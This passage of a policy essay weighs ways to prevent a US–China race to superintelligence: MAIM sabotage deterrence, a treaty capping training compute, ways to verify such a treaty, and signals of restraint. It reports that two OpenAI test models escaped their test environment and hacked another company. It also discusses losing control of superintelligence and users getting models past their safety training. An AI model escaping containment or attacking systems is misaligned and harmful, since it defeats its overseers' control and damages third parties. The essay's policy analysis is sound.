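Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because sabotage comes before any enemy strike, so nothing has to survive one. They add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and they want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

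Their reply answers the objections about surviving forces and identifying the attacker. It does not address the need for a clear and visible trigger, which is more pressing for a government that must act before anything has happened. The Iranian comparison is also limited because Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

MAIM can keep the peace only if rivals detect a bid for AI dominance in time to sabotage it, both sides roughly agree on what counts as such a bid, the sabotage works, and the victim doesn't retaliate with something worse.

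### Seeing a bid in time

Spies can most easily count chips, data centres and computing power. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, like Brundage, doubts that such counts show how far a country has got with AI. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and across many companies and sites, which would stretch any intelligence service. Spying also creates a problem, because a state that can see enough of a rival's project to judge the danger can probably copy some of the work.

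Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order sabotage. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence were good. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance. If analysts recognise 90 percent of these bids but also mistake 10 percent of ordinary projects for bids, they will raise the alarm over 45 bids and 95 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

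How much time a rival would have is also in dispute. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Delaney points out that very slow progress would also be a problem for the theory, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. MAIM therefore suits progress that is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to react.

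Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, which could make projects easier to see. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see without the inspections. The state could instead threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but MIRI likens this to blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

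Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would push rivals toward rash attacks in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair defence against the charge that their proposal creates the danger, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work when neither side can see clearly. Their plans for better monitoring also depend on cooperation that the rivals haven't agreed to yet.

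### Agreeing on what would provoke an attack

AI research has no boundary as obvious as the one between owning a nuclear missile and launching it. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at a recursion, for example when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research with no human involvement. But companies can approach this point through what strategists call salami slicing. They can give their systems a slightly larger share of the work each month, and no single step may seem to justify an attack.

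MIRI also worries that a line drawn at full automation comes very late. An AI system that writes ordinary software well can probably help with AI research too, and developers often find ways to improve a model after training it. A company could therefore move quickly from an accepted use of AI to a forbidden one, perhaps without planning to.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not work, but deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that uncertainty restrains Russia, which doesn't know exactly which intrusions by its jets or drones would lead a NATO country to shoot them down.

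These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but in both cases the forbidden act is an event the victim will notice, and a government that refrains from it gives up little. A government that stays well clear of an uncertain line in AI research may give up valuable medicines and economic growth, so it has more reason to find out how far it can go.

If talks fail to settle where the line is, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild sabotage to show where it is. This fits poorly with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim knows that it was sabotage, who did it and why. A company whose training run fails for no apparent reason may blame its own engineers. The attacker could explain itself in private, but it would then lose some of the protection of secrecy.

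The warning must also reach people who can act on it. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. Chinese threats against the US government would achieve little unless it was willing and able to restrain those companies.

### Making sabotage work

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be spread among many operators and sites, which makes it harder to disable all at once. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept progressing, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges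 that this is a small sample.

Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack came could probably prevent it. A threat of sabotage might therefore encourage the threatened state to hurry.

Sabotage that only delays a project could still be useful, because the gap between rivals makes a bid dangerous. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, its rival catches up. However, the rival might have to sabotage the project repeatedly, and the leader could retaliate in kind.

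Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that appeared within days of the original paper. They argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, since either way it has no project, so a state threatened with sabotage may as well try to continue.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let G be what a state would gain from a successful bid compared with giving up, C the extra loss it would suffer if sabotage stopped the bid, and s the probability that sabotage works. The bid is worth (1 − s) × G − s × C, so the threat deters it only if

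s > G / (G + C).

If C is zero, as the RAND objection implies, the threat deters only if sabotage is certain to work. If G is 10 and C is 1, perhaps because the state would have wasted a large investment, sabotage has to work more than about 91 percent of the time. If G is still 10 but C is also 10, it has to work more than 50 percent of the time.

A state can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening greater harm. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, from punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. MIRI argues that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, because denial alone would be too weak. Punishment carries a greater risk of escalation than denial.

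Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protecting itself, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer research methods if sabotage threatened only the riskiest ones. If it continued anyway, other states would at least learn how determined it was. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that MAIM is useless unless it stops the race, but it claims less than the original paper, which suggested that no power would dare attempt an outright grab for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that few states would continue if they expected such a strong response, though the RAND objection gives a reason to doubt this.

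### Keeping the victim from escalating

A state can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the US government indicated that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. They expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

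How much risk of war a state should accept to avoid subordination depends on how bad it considers each outcome. Suppose it thinks a rival's project has a 50 percent chance of leading to its subordination, and that sabotage has a 60 percent chance of preventing this. Sabotage then lowers the chance of subordination from 50 percent to 20 percent. If the state considers subordination and war equally bad, it gains from sabotage as long as the chance of starting a war is below 30 percent. If it considers subordination twice as bad as war, it would accept a risk of up to 60 percent.

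The Lowy Institute essay takes this reasoning further, arguing that the prospect of destruction stops deterring either state when the winner would gain permanent supremacy and the loser would face permanent subordination. If this is right, threats of sabotage become more believable, since a desperate state will take great risks to carry them out. But the threatened state may be just as desperate, and so less likely to back down.

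Denial could still work against a government that no threat of punishment would deter, because even a determined government can't finish a project if its hardware is broken. The Lowy argument therefore weakens the case for the upper rungs of the ladder more than the case for MAIM as a whole. But it also makes MAIM depend even more on whether sabotage works.

Rehman and colleagues also fear that the two countries would watch each other with near paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They describe the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack, and a government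 that regards its AI industry as legitimate business is unlikely to accept that it was the aggressor. To prevent escalation, norms would therefore have to change in both countries before the first serious attack.

MAIM is also less mutual for countries without advanced AI projects. China has AI projects that the United States could attack in return. Russia has far less to lose from such attacks, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason to sabotage rivals' projects because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

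Delaney estimates how likely the theory is to hold, with the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they illustrate how a theory can be plausible at each step and still probably not describe what happens.

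### Whether there will be a bid to deter

In his 2026 essay, Mazarr also questions whether the sudden grab for power that MAIM is designed to prevent will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with long delays before discoveries become weapons or products. There would then be no single moment when one state could gain control over all the others. Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered a similar point by arguing that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. This disagreement is about how AI will develop, so arguments about deterrence can't settle it. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believe in a sudden breakthrough may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

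His preferred alternative combines restraint with resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry better able to withstand attack. Both proposals would make sabotage harder, whereas MAIM depends on sabotage remaining possible.

MIRI accepts that states may need to threaten one another but would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Governments can monitor these more easily than the work of an AI research team, and a rival would have more time to respond to a violation. However, countries would have to forgo or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence could lead to verified limits. They argue that wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can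 detect cheating and stop it.

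## Agreeing to limit development

Under an agreement to limit development, governments would jointly give up trying to build superintelligence, whereas a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project leaves the rival free to try. If nobody built superintelligence, nobody would have to fear a rival that had it, and companies would have less reason to skip safety work to finish first. But each government would need a way to know that the others had stopped.

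### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence from two assumptions, which they take from supporters of racing without defending them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this, act rationally and put survival first.

AI would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved that state's armed forces too quickly for rivals to match. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see early on that they were losing and interfere. The leading state would also need a way to avoid nuclear retaliation, since a country that could still destroy its cities would not be at its mercy.

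If both beliefs are true and the United States starts a project, Chinese leaders would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent, so they would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike, hoping to avoid nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its work secret, but rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race. The race would then be close, and the leader would not have the extra time for safety that a large lead was supposed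 to provide.

The leading country is in a difficult position whether or not its rival can steal its research. If China can steal American research, it will keep pace and the United States will gain little from its effort. If it can't, it may see force as the only way to stop the American project.

A project that survived all this could still ruin its owner. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if it got out of control, and the rapid improvement that a decisive advantage requires would leave engineers little time to develop ways to control it. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how courts could enforce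 rulings against an agency with that much power.

These payoffs illustrate how much two such countries would need to trust each other to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

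But the 11 percent depends heavily on how little a country gains by racing alone. If that is worth W instead of 2, and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is better only if

p > 1 / (11 − W).

When W is 9, holding back is the better choice only if a government is more than 50 percent confident in its rival. When W is 10 or more, holding back is never the better choice, however confident the government is. An agreement that would survive with weak verification if both governments were frightened might therefore need very strong verification if one of them thought it could win safely.

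### Do governments share these beliefs?

Chinese leaders may not share them. CNAS found that AGI does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley. Karl Mueller, who contributed a chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. China would then have more reason to spy on American projects than to attack them.

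Katzke and Futerman would answer that the United States has no reason to race against a country that isn't racing. That argument addresses Americans who want superintelligence only because they fear a Chinese one. Others want it for its own benefits, or expect China to change its mind in a few years and hope to finish before then. They see an opportunity in China not yet understanding the stakes. The danger is that Chinese leaders could realize what is at stake when the American project is nearly complete, and have very little time to respond except by force.

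Rational governments can also disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate them. They consider those outcomes equally bad, so they race. An agreement would change their decision only if it brought the risk from China below 10 percent. Leaders who trusted their engineers more, and put the risk of losing control at 2 percent, would stop only if an agreement brought the risk from China below 2 percent.

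The argument also assumes that everyone in a state has the same interests. The end of liberal democracy would be a disaster for American citizens, but the official who ended up in charge of the system would gain power from it. A ruling party that already answers to no voters would have less to lose. War and loss of control threaten leaders along with everyone else, so the argument has to depend mainly on these two dangers.

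### A draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that required more than an agreed amount of computation to develop, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much stricter proposal for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think might take decades. They mainly fear human extinction, but they also expect a halt to reduce the risk of war.

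The limits apply to training, the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the scale of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the work |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
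| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would already have covered it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They set the threshold low because they expect better methods to produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. The ban could exempt safe, specialised systems, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars.

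The draft would also give each government 120 days to find every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The government would have to move these chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit, and update its register of them every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries might join later. A technical body would run the system day to day, but either country could veto its decisions. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would see all the code and data but could not take copies. Developers could use only methods on an approved list.

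A government that discovered an illegal training run would have to stop and report it. The draft treats unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers would not need to prove what the developers intended. The parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project or disable its chips. Having the chips in a few known places would make this easier.

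This partly resembles MAIM, but a limit on the number of computing operations is much clearer than "a bid for dominance". A government that had signed the agreement would also find it harder to call the response unprovoked. That government's nuclear weapons would be just as dangerous, though, and disabling an American or Chinese data centre could still start a war. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face action against their projects. An agreement could therefore make war between the great powers less likely while causing smaller conflicts with outsiders.

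The vetoes could also be a weakness. The council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice searches of suspected sites, and every member must consent to its decisions. Taken alone, these rules would let a member block a search of its own territory. The United States and China would therefore still need to gather evidence independently, as the draft expects.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, the world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Their proposal also lets people keep using existing chips and models, so there would be less warning if a country broke out of the agreement. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

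### Calls for the ability to slow down

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign such an agreement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down. They signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

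The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a request for tools to slow this research if necessary, not for a pause. The signatories, who include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagree about what those tools should be. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form they should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

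The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field, and Meta declined to comment.

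In a September essay, Amodei also called for pacing AI development. By the middle of that month, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments have since agreed on a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, but these steps fall far short of a cap on AI development.

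The July statement fits Katzke and Futerman's view that competitors would slow down if they could trust one another to do the same. It is weak evidence for that view, because signing did not require the companies to delay a product or admit an inspector. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the company Thinking Machines, saw the statement as valuable for establishing common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That could help competitors who are each waiting to learn whether the others are worried, but they would still need a way to check what the others did next.

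### Checking compliance

Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so governments could record new ones in a register as they leave the factory and check later deliveries against it. Chips sold before the counting began are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding some.

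Even a fairly small hidden stock of chips would matter. By their figures, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would take about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A stock of 1,600, costing about 50 million dollars at 2025 prices, would reach it in a week. Crossing that limit would not produce superintelligence, since companies passed it long ago. But 16,000 hidden chips running at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in a little over ten weeks. Real training runs are slower because chips spend some time waiting for data, but inspectors would still have only months to find the site.

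Inspecting declared data centres is the most mature verification method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. The precedent is START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Security cameras are already standard in data centres, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors could check a building's design for hidden rooms, as they do in nuclear inspections. These measures can show whether someone has added, removed or tampered with chips in a declared data centre, but they do not cover undeclared ones.

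Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Power use and other external measurements may reveal whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one, without anyone reading the code. But these measurements wouldn't show what the model was for or how capable it was, and this method is less mature. Chips may one day be able to report their work securely to remote inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think that inspectors need physical access for now. A cap on training would also become less useful if developers started improving AI mainly by using more computation after training, and Scher and colleagues see early signs of this.

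Governments would rely mostly on intelligence to find undeclared sites. Infrared images can show the heat from a large data centre, and suppliers' records can reveal orders for specialised equipment other than chips. Researchers might report illegal work if the agreement protected and rewarded them. Governments have decades of experience with these methods, and several nuclear treaties barred the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring, including by satellite. The methods work best against large sites with many staff and less well against projects that are small, scattered, or hidden inside an ordinary commercial data centre.

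Combining detection methods helps, but perhaps less than it seems. If four methods each missed a hidden data centre half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But a government could make several methods fail at once by building underground, using its own power station and choosing loyal staff.

Research is the hardest thing to check. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors who began by watching groups of 16 chips would have to watch groups of about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the limit. The draft agreement therefore also bans research into better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills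 for this work, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But researchers can come up with better methods without a data centre, and a government could keep a handful of them away from the interviews. Counting chips might work well for the first few years of an agreement and then become steadily less useful.

### The "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two scholars of arms control, doubt that better inspection technology would solve the problem. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. It is also built into much of the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals a lot of other information.

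Nuclear power has neither feature to the same degree. An International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who examined a general-purpose AI model might see its design, its training data and how the armed forces used it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI", but Katzke and Futerman suggest such an agency as one possibility.

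Katzke and Futerman use the same theory and agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But they think superintelligence is different, because building it would require unusually large data centres and because no economy or army depends on it yet. They suggest keeping the computers that train the largest models apart from those that run military systems, so that inspectors at one site would not learn about the other.

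If an agreement also bans all training above 10²⁴ operations, whatever its purpose, inspectors only need to detect a large run and don't have to decide whether it is civilian or military. MIRI's draft loses some of this advantage because it permits training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations on condition that foreign inspectors see all the code and data. A simpler agreement could check only for very large runs, which would reveal fewer secrets but be worse at catching new methods that made small runs dangerous.

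Secret military data centres are a harder problem. China could not be sure that the United States was obeying the limit unless it could check computers the Pentagon uses, and American officials would have good reasons to refuse even if their country was obeying it.

### A cartel to mark military systems

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise, rather than trying to limit AI itself. They point out that governments have done this with other technologies, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, but kept space rockets above ground, where the rockets could lift heavier loads. This allowed anyone with a satellite to tell the two apart.

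AI tends to have the opposite effect. An autonomous warship needs no cabins or life support, so it could look just like a cargo ship. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel, a small club that sets common rules for its members and stricter ones for outsiders. Members might put cryptographic marks in military AI systems, run them on separate hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in ways that ordinary products do not. They would audit one another and give access to military AI technology only to those who follow the rules.

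Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Armed forces are rich customers and could refuse to buy from companies outside it. The American chemical industry accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also provide services that companies can't, such as the customs checks behind the Kimberley Process, which aims to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars.

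A mark can prove that a system is military, but an unmarked system is not necessarily civilian, since a government that wanted to cheat could use an unmarked commercial model to guide its drones. Vaynman and Volpe hope that early adoption of common standards would make secret programmes more expensive and difficult, just as Iran's earlier safeguards commitments made its nuclear work harder to hide. In the bargaining model, clearer marking would help states judge each other's strength, but it would do little to reduce the fear that a rival will break its word once it is strong, and it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

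Their proposal also assumes that such fears are exaggerated. Vaynman and Volpe say that a cartel is possible only if reaching AGI first does not let a state eliminate its adversaries and cheating brings only small, brief advantages. Katzke and Futerman assume nearly the opposite. The cartel might work if AI spreads gradually, but the case for halting development to prevent a war would then be much weaker. If AI could bring sudden dominance, the cartel would probably collapse, and a ban would be worth having if governments could enforce it.

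### How to test verification

Governments could learn a lot about verification before agreeing to limit AI development. A host country could hide several groups of chips, run both permitted and forbidden work on declared ones, and invite inspectors to find the violations using only the methods a treaty would allow. Neither the inspectors nor the staff at most sites should know how many violations there are. The people hiding the violations should have a state's money and skill, because catching a careless company would be weak evidence that inspectors could catch a government.

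The inspectors would have to be quick as well as accurate. In the example of 16,000 hidden chips, they might have time for two monthly searches before the work was finished. If each search had a 20 percent chance of success, they would have only a 36 percent chance of finding the site in time. To raise that to 90 percent, each search would need about a 68 percent chance of success. The inspectors would also have to examine many innocent sites without making false accusations, which could set off the kind of attack the agreement was meant to prevent.

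A separate team would then try to work out what else the inspectors' notes and measurements revealed, such as how a company trained its models or what the armed forces used them for. Governments would have much less reason to refuse inspections if this team learned little, but if it learned a lot, Vaynman and Volpe's objection would stand even if the inspectors had caught all the cheating.

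## Reassuring rivals and withstanding attack

A government that fears an attack on its AI industry can do more than threaten to retaliate. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three strategies for averting such attacks. A state can "protect and preempt", trying to make an attack fail, for example by defending its data centres or by disabling the rival's weapons first. It can "threaten and respond", so that the attacker expects to be punished. Or it can "reassure and reward", which makes not attacking more attractive.

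Threats work poorly against cyberattacks and sabotage, because a rival that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. Protection and reassurance don't depend on catching the attacker. Threats also work poorly against a state losing the race, which might accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for greater damage to the leader's.

Mueller assumes that leaders start wars by choice, not by accident. They compare what they expect from attacking and from doing nothing, and if doing nothing looks bad enough, even a desperate war can look better. He gives Japan in 1941 as an example, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. Protecting against an attack makes attacking look worse to a rival, and reassuring the rival makes doing nothing look better.

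### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest give the most detailed account of how reassurance might work. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would credibly show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, which they call "trampling", even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. It could still develop AI as fast as it liked, without having to maintain parity with its rivals.

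They argue that this is in the United States' own interest. A war with China would badly harm the United States even if it won, so giving up the ability to overpower China may be worth it if that makes war less likely. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

Most of their proposals would bind the US government, although private companies build the most advanced American AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy what these companies develop, and that rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

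### Why such a promise is hard to believe

The promise has to hold after power has shifted. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If a government behaves well while others can hurt it, that is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Penalties can also lose their force, since a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown tenfold.

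A government's intentions can also change. Standard models of signalling treat them as hidden but fixed, whereas governments lose elections and leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, because game theorists refer to a player's hidden characteristics as its "type". A rival might believe that today's American leaders are peaceful and still fear their successors. It might also expect any leader to become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. Nobody has held that much power before, so the rival could not look to precedent for reassurance.

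A short model in their appendix shows how little doubt it takes to cause a war. Let V be the harm the rival would suffer if it were trampled, c the cost to it of a preventive war, and p the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. Waiting costs the rival p × V on average, and attacking costs it c. It therefore holds back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If being trampled would be five times as bad as a preventive war, the rival attacks once it thinks the chance of a change of heart is above 20 percent. If it would be twenty times as bad, the threshold drops to 5 percent.

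Patell and Guest use this result to show that a promise backed by a penalty can fail. But a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter one that became aggressive later. Changing intentions are therefore dangerous mainly when the penalty is too small, or when later leaders want dominance more than anyone expected.

### Four costly signals

A costly signal can work by revealing a government's intentions or by changing what the government would gain from breaking its word. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the government bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later behaviour.

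| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | No |
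| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them if it keeps its promise | Leaving assets with a third party | Yes, if the assets are worth at least as much as the gain from dominance |

A state can show resolve by mobilising troops or maintaining a base abroad, because a weakly committed state might not think these worth the money. Such spending cannot show restraint in the same way, because an aggressive government has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. Suppose such a war would do the United States 3 units of harm, and dominance would be worth 10 units to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 3 units to prevent the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 13, since it would avoid the war and gain dominance as well. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore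 also deter the restrained one. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a base, fail for the same reason, since the government bears them whether or not it goes on to abuse its power.

Tying hands avoids this trap because it penalizes only a government that breaks its word. The rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces, as long as the penalty would restrain both. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with whoever broke it, but a dominant state might no longer care about those dealings.

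Patell and Guest think a leader might still prefer to be admired as a source of prosperity than to rule as a tyrant. They cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that fear of losing a good reputation can make assurances more credible. But an experiment on ordinary disputes is weak evidence about a state that no longer needs anyone's approval. Patell and Guest conclude that reputation alone is probably not enough.

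Reducible costs, which are upfront expenses that are offset later if a government acts as it signalled, are a more solid basis for a signal than reputation. The political scientist Kai Quek's original example is a bomb shelter, which is expensive but saves lives if war comes, so building one signals a willingness to fight. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that a government recovers its money by staying peaceful. They consider this one of the more promising signals, though hardly any government has tried it for this purpose. The sum at stake would still have to match the value of dominance.

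### Making it impossible to break the promise

A more ambitious approach is to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lack dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might guarantee that they would refuse to use those abilities even if the government ordered them to. A rival that was sure of either guarantee would not need to guess at American intentions.

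Guaranteeing that a system lacks dangerous abilities would take deliberate effort, because these abilities tend to appear as a system becomes more capable in general. It is also difficult to guarantee that a system will refuse dangerous requests. Users have repeatedly got AI systems to do things that developers trained them not to do. Anyone who has a copy of a model can also cheaply remove much of that training, and an American government that wanted to break its promise would have a copy.

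The guarantee would also have to cover systems the rival had never seen, which might require the rival to track most of the computing power in the United States. It would have to cover inventions too, because an AI system that refused to design weapons might still discover a material or manufacturing method that human engineers could turn into a weapon. Banning all such research would give up much of what makes advanced AI valuable.

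AI systems may also help to build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a new one unless the new one carried the same guarantee. If this worked, a promise made today could bind every later generation of American AI. But it could also increase the danger of losing control of AI, because engineers would find it harder to correct a system that had gone wrong, and somebody could use the same method to lock in malicious rules permanently.

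### Steps a government could take soon

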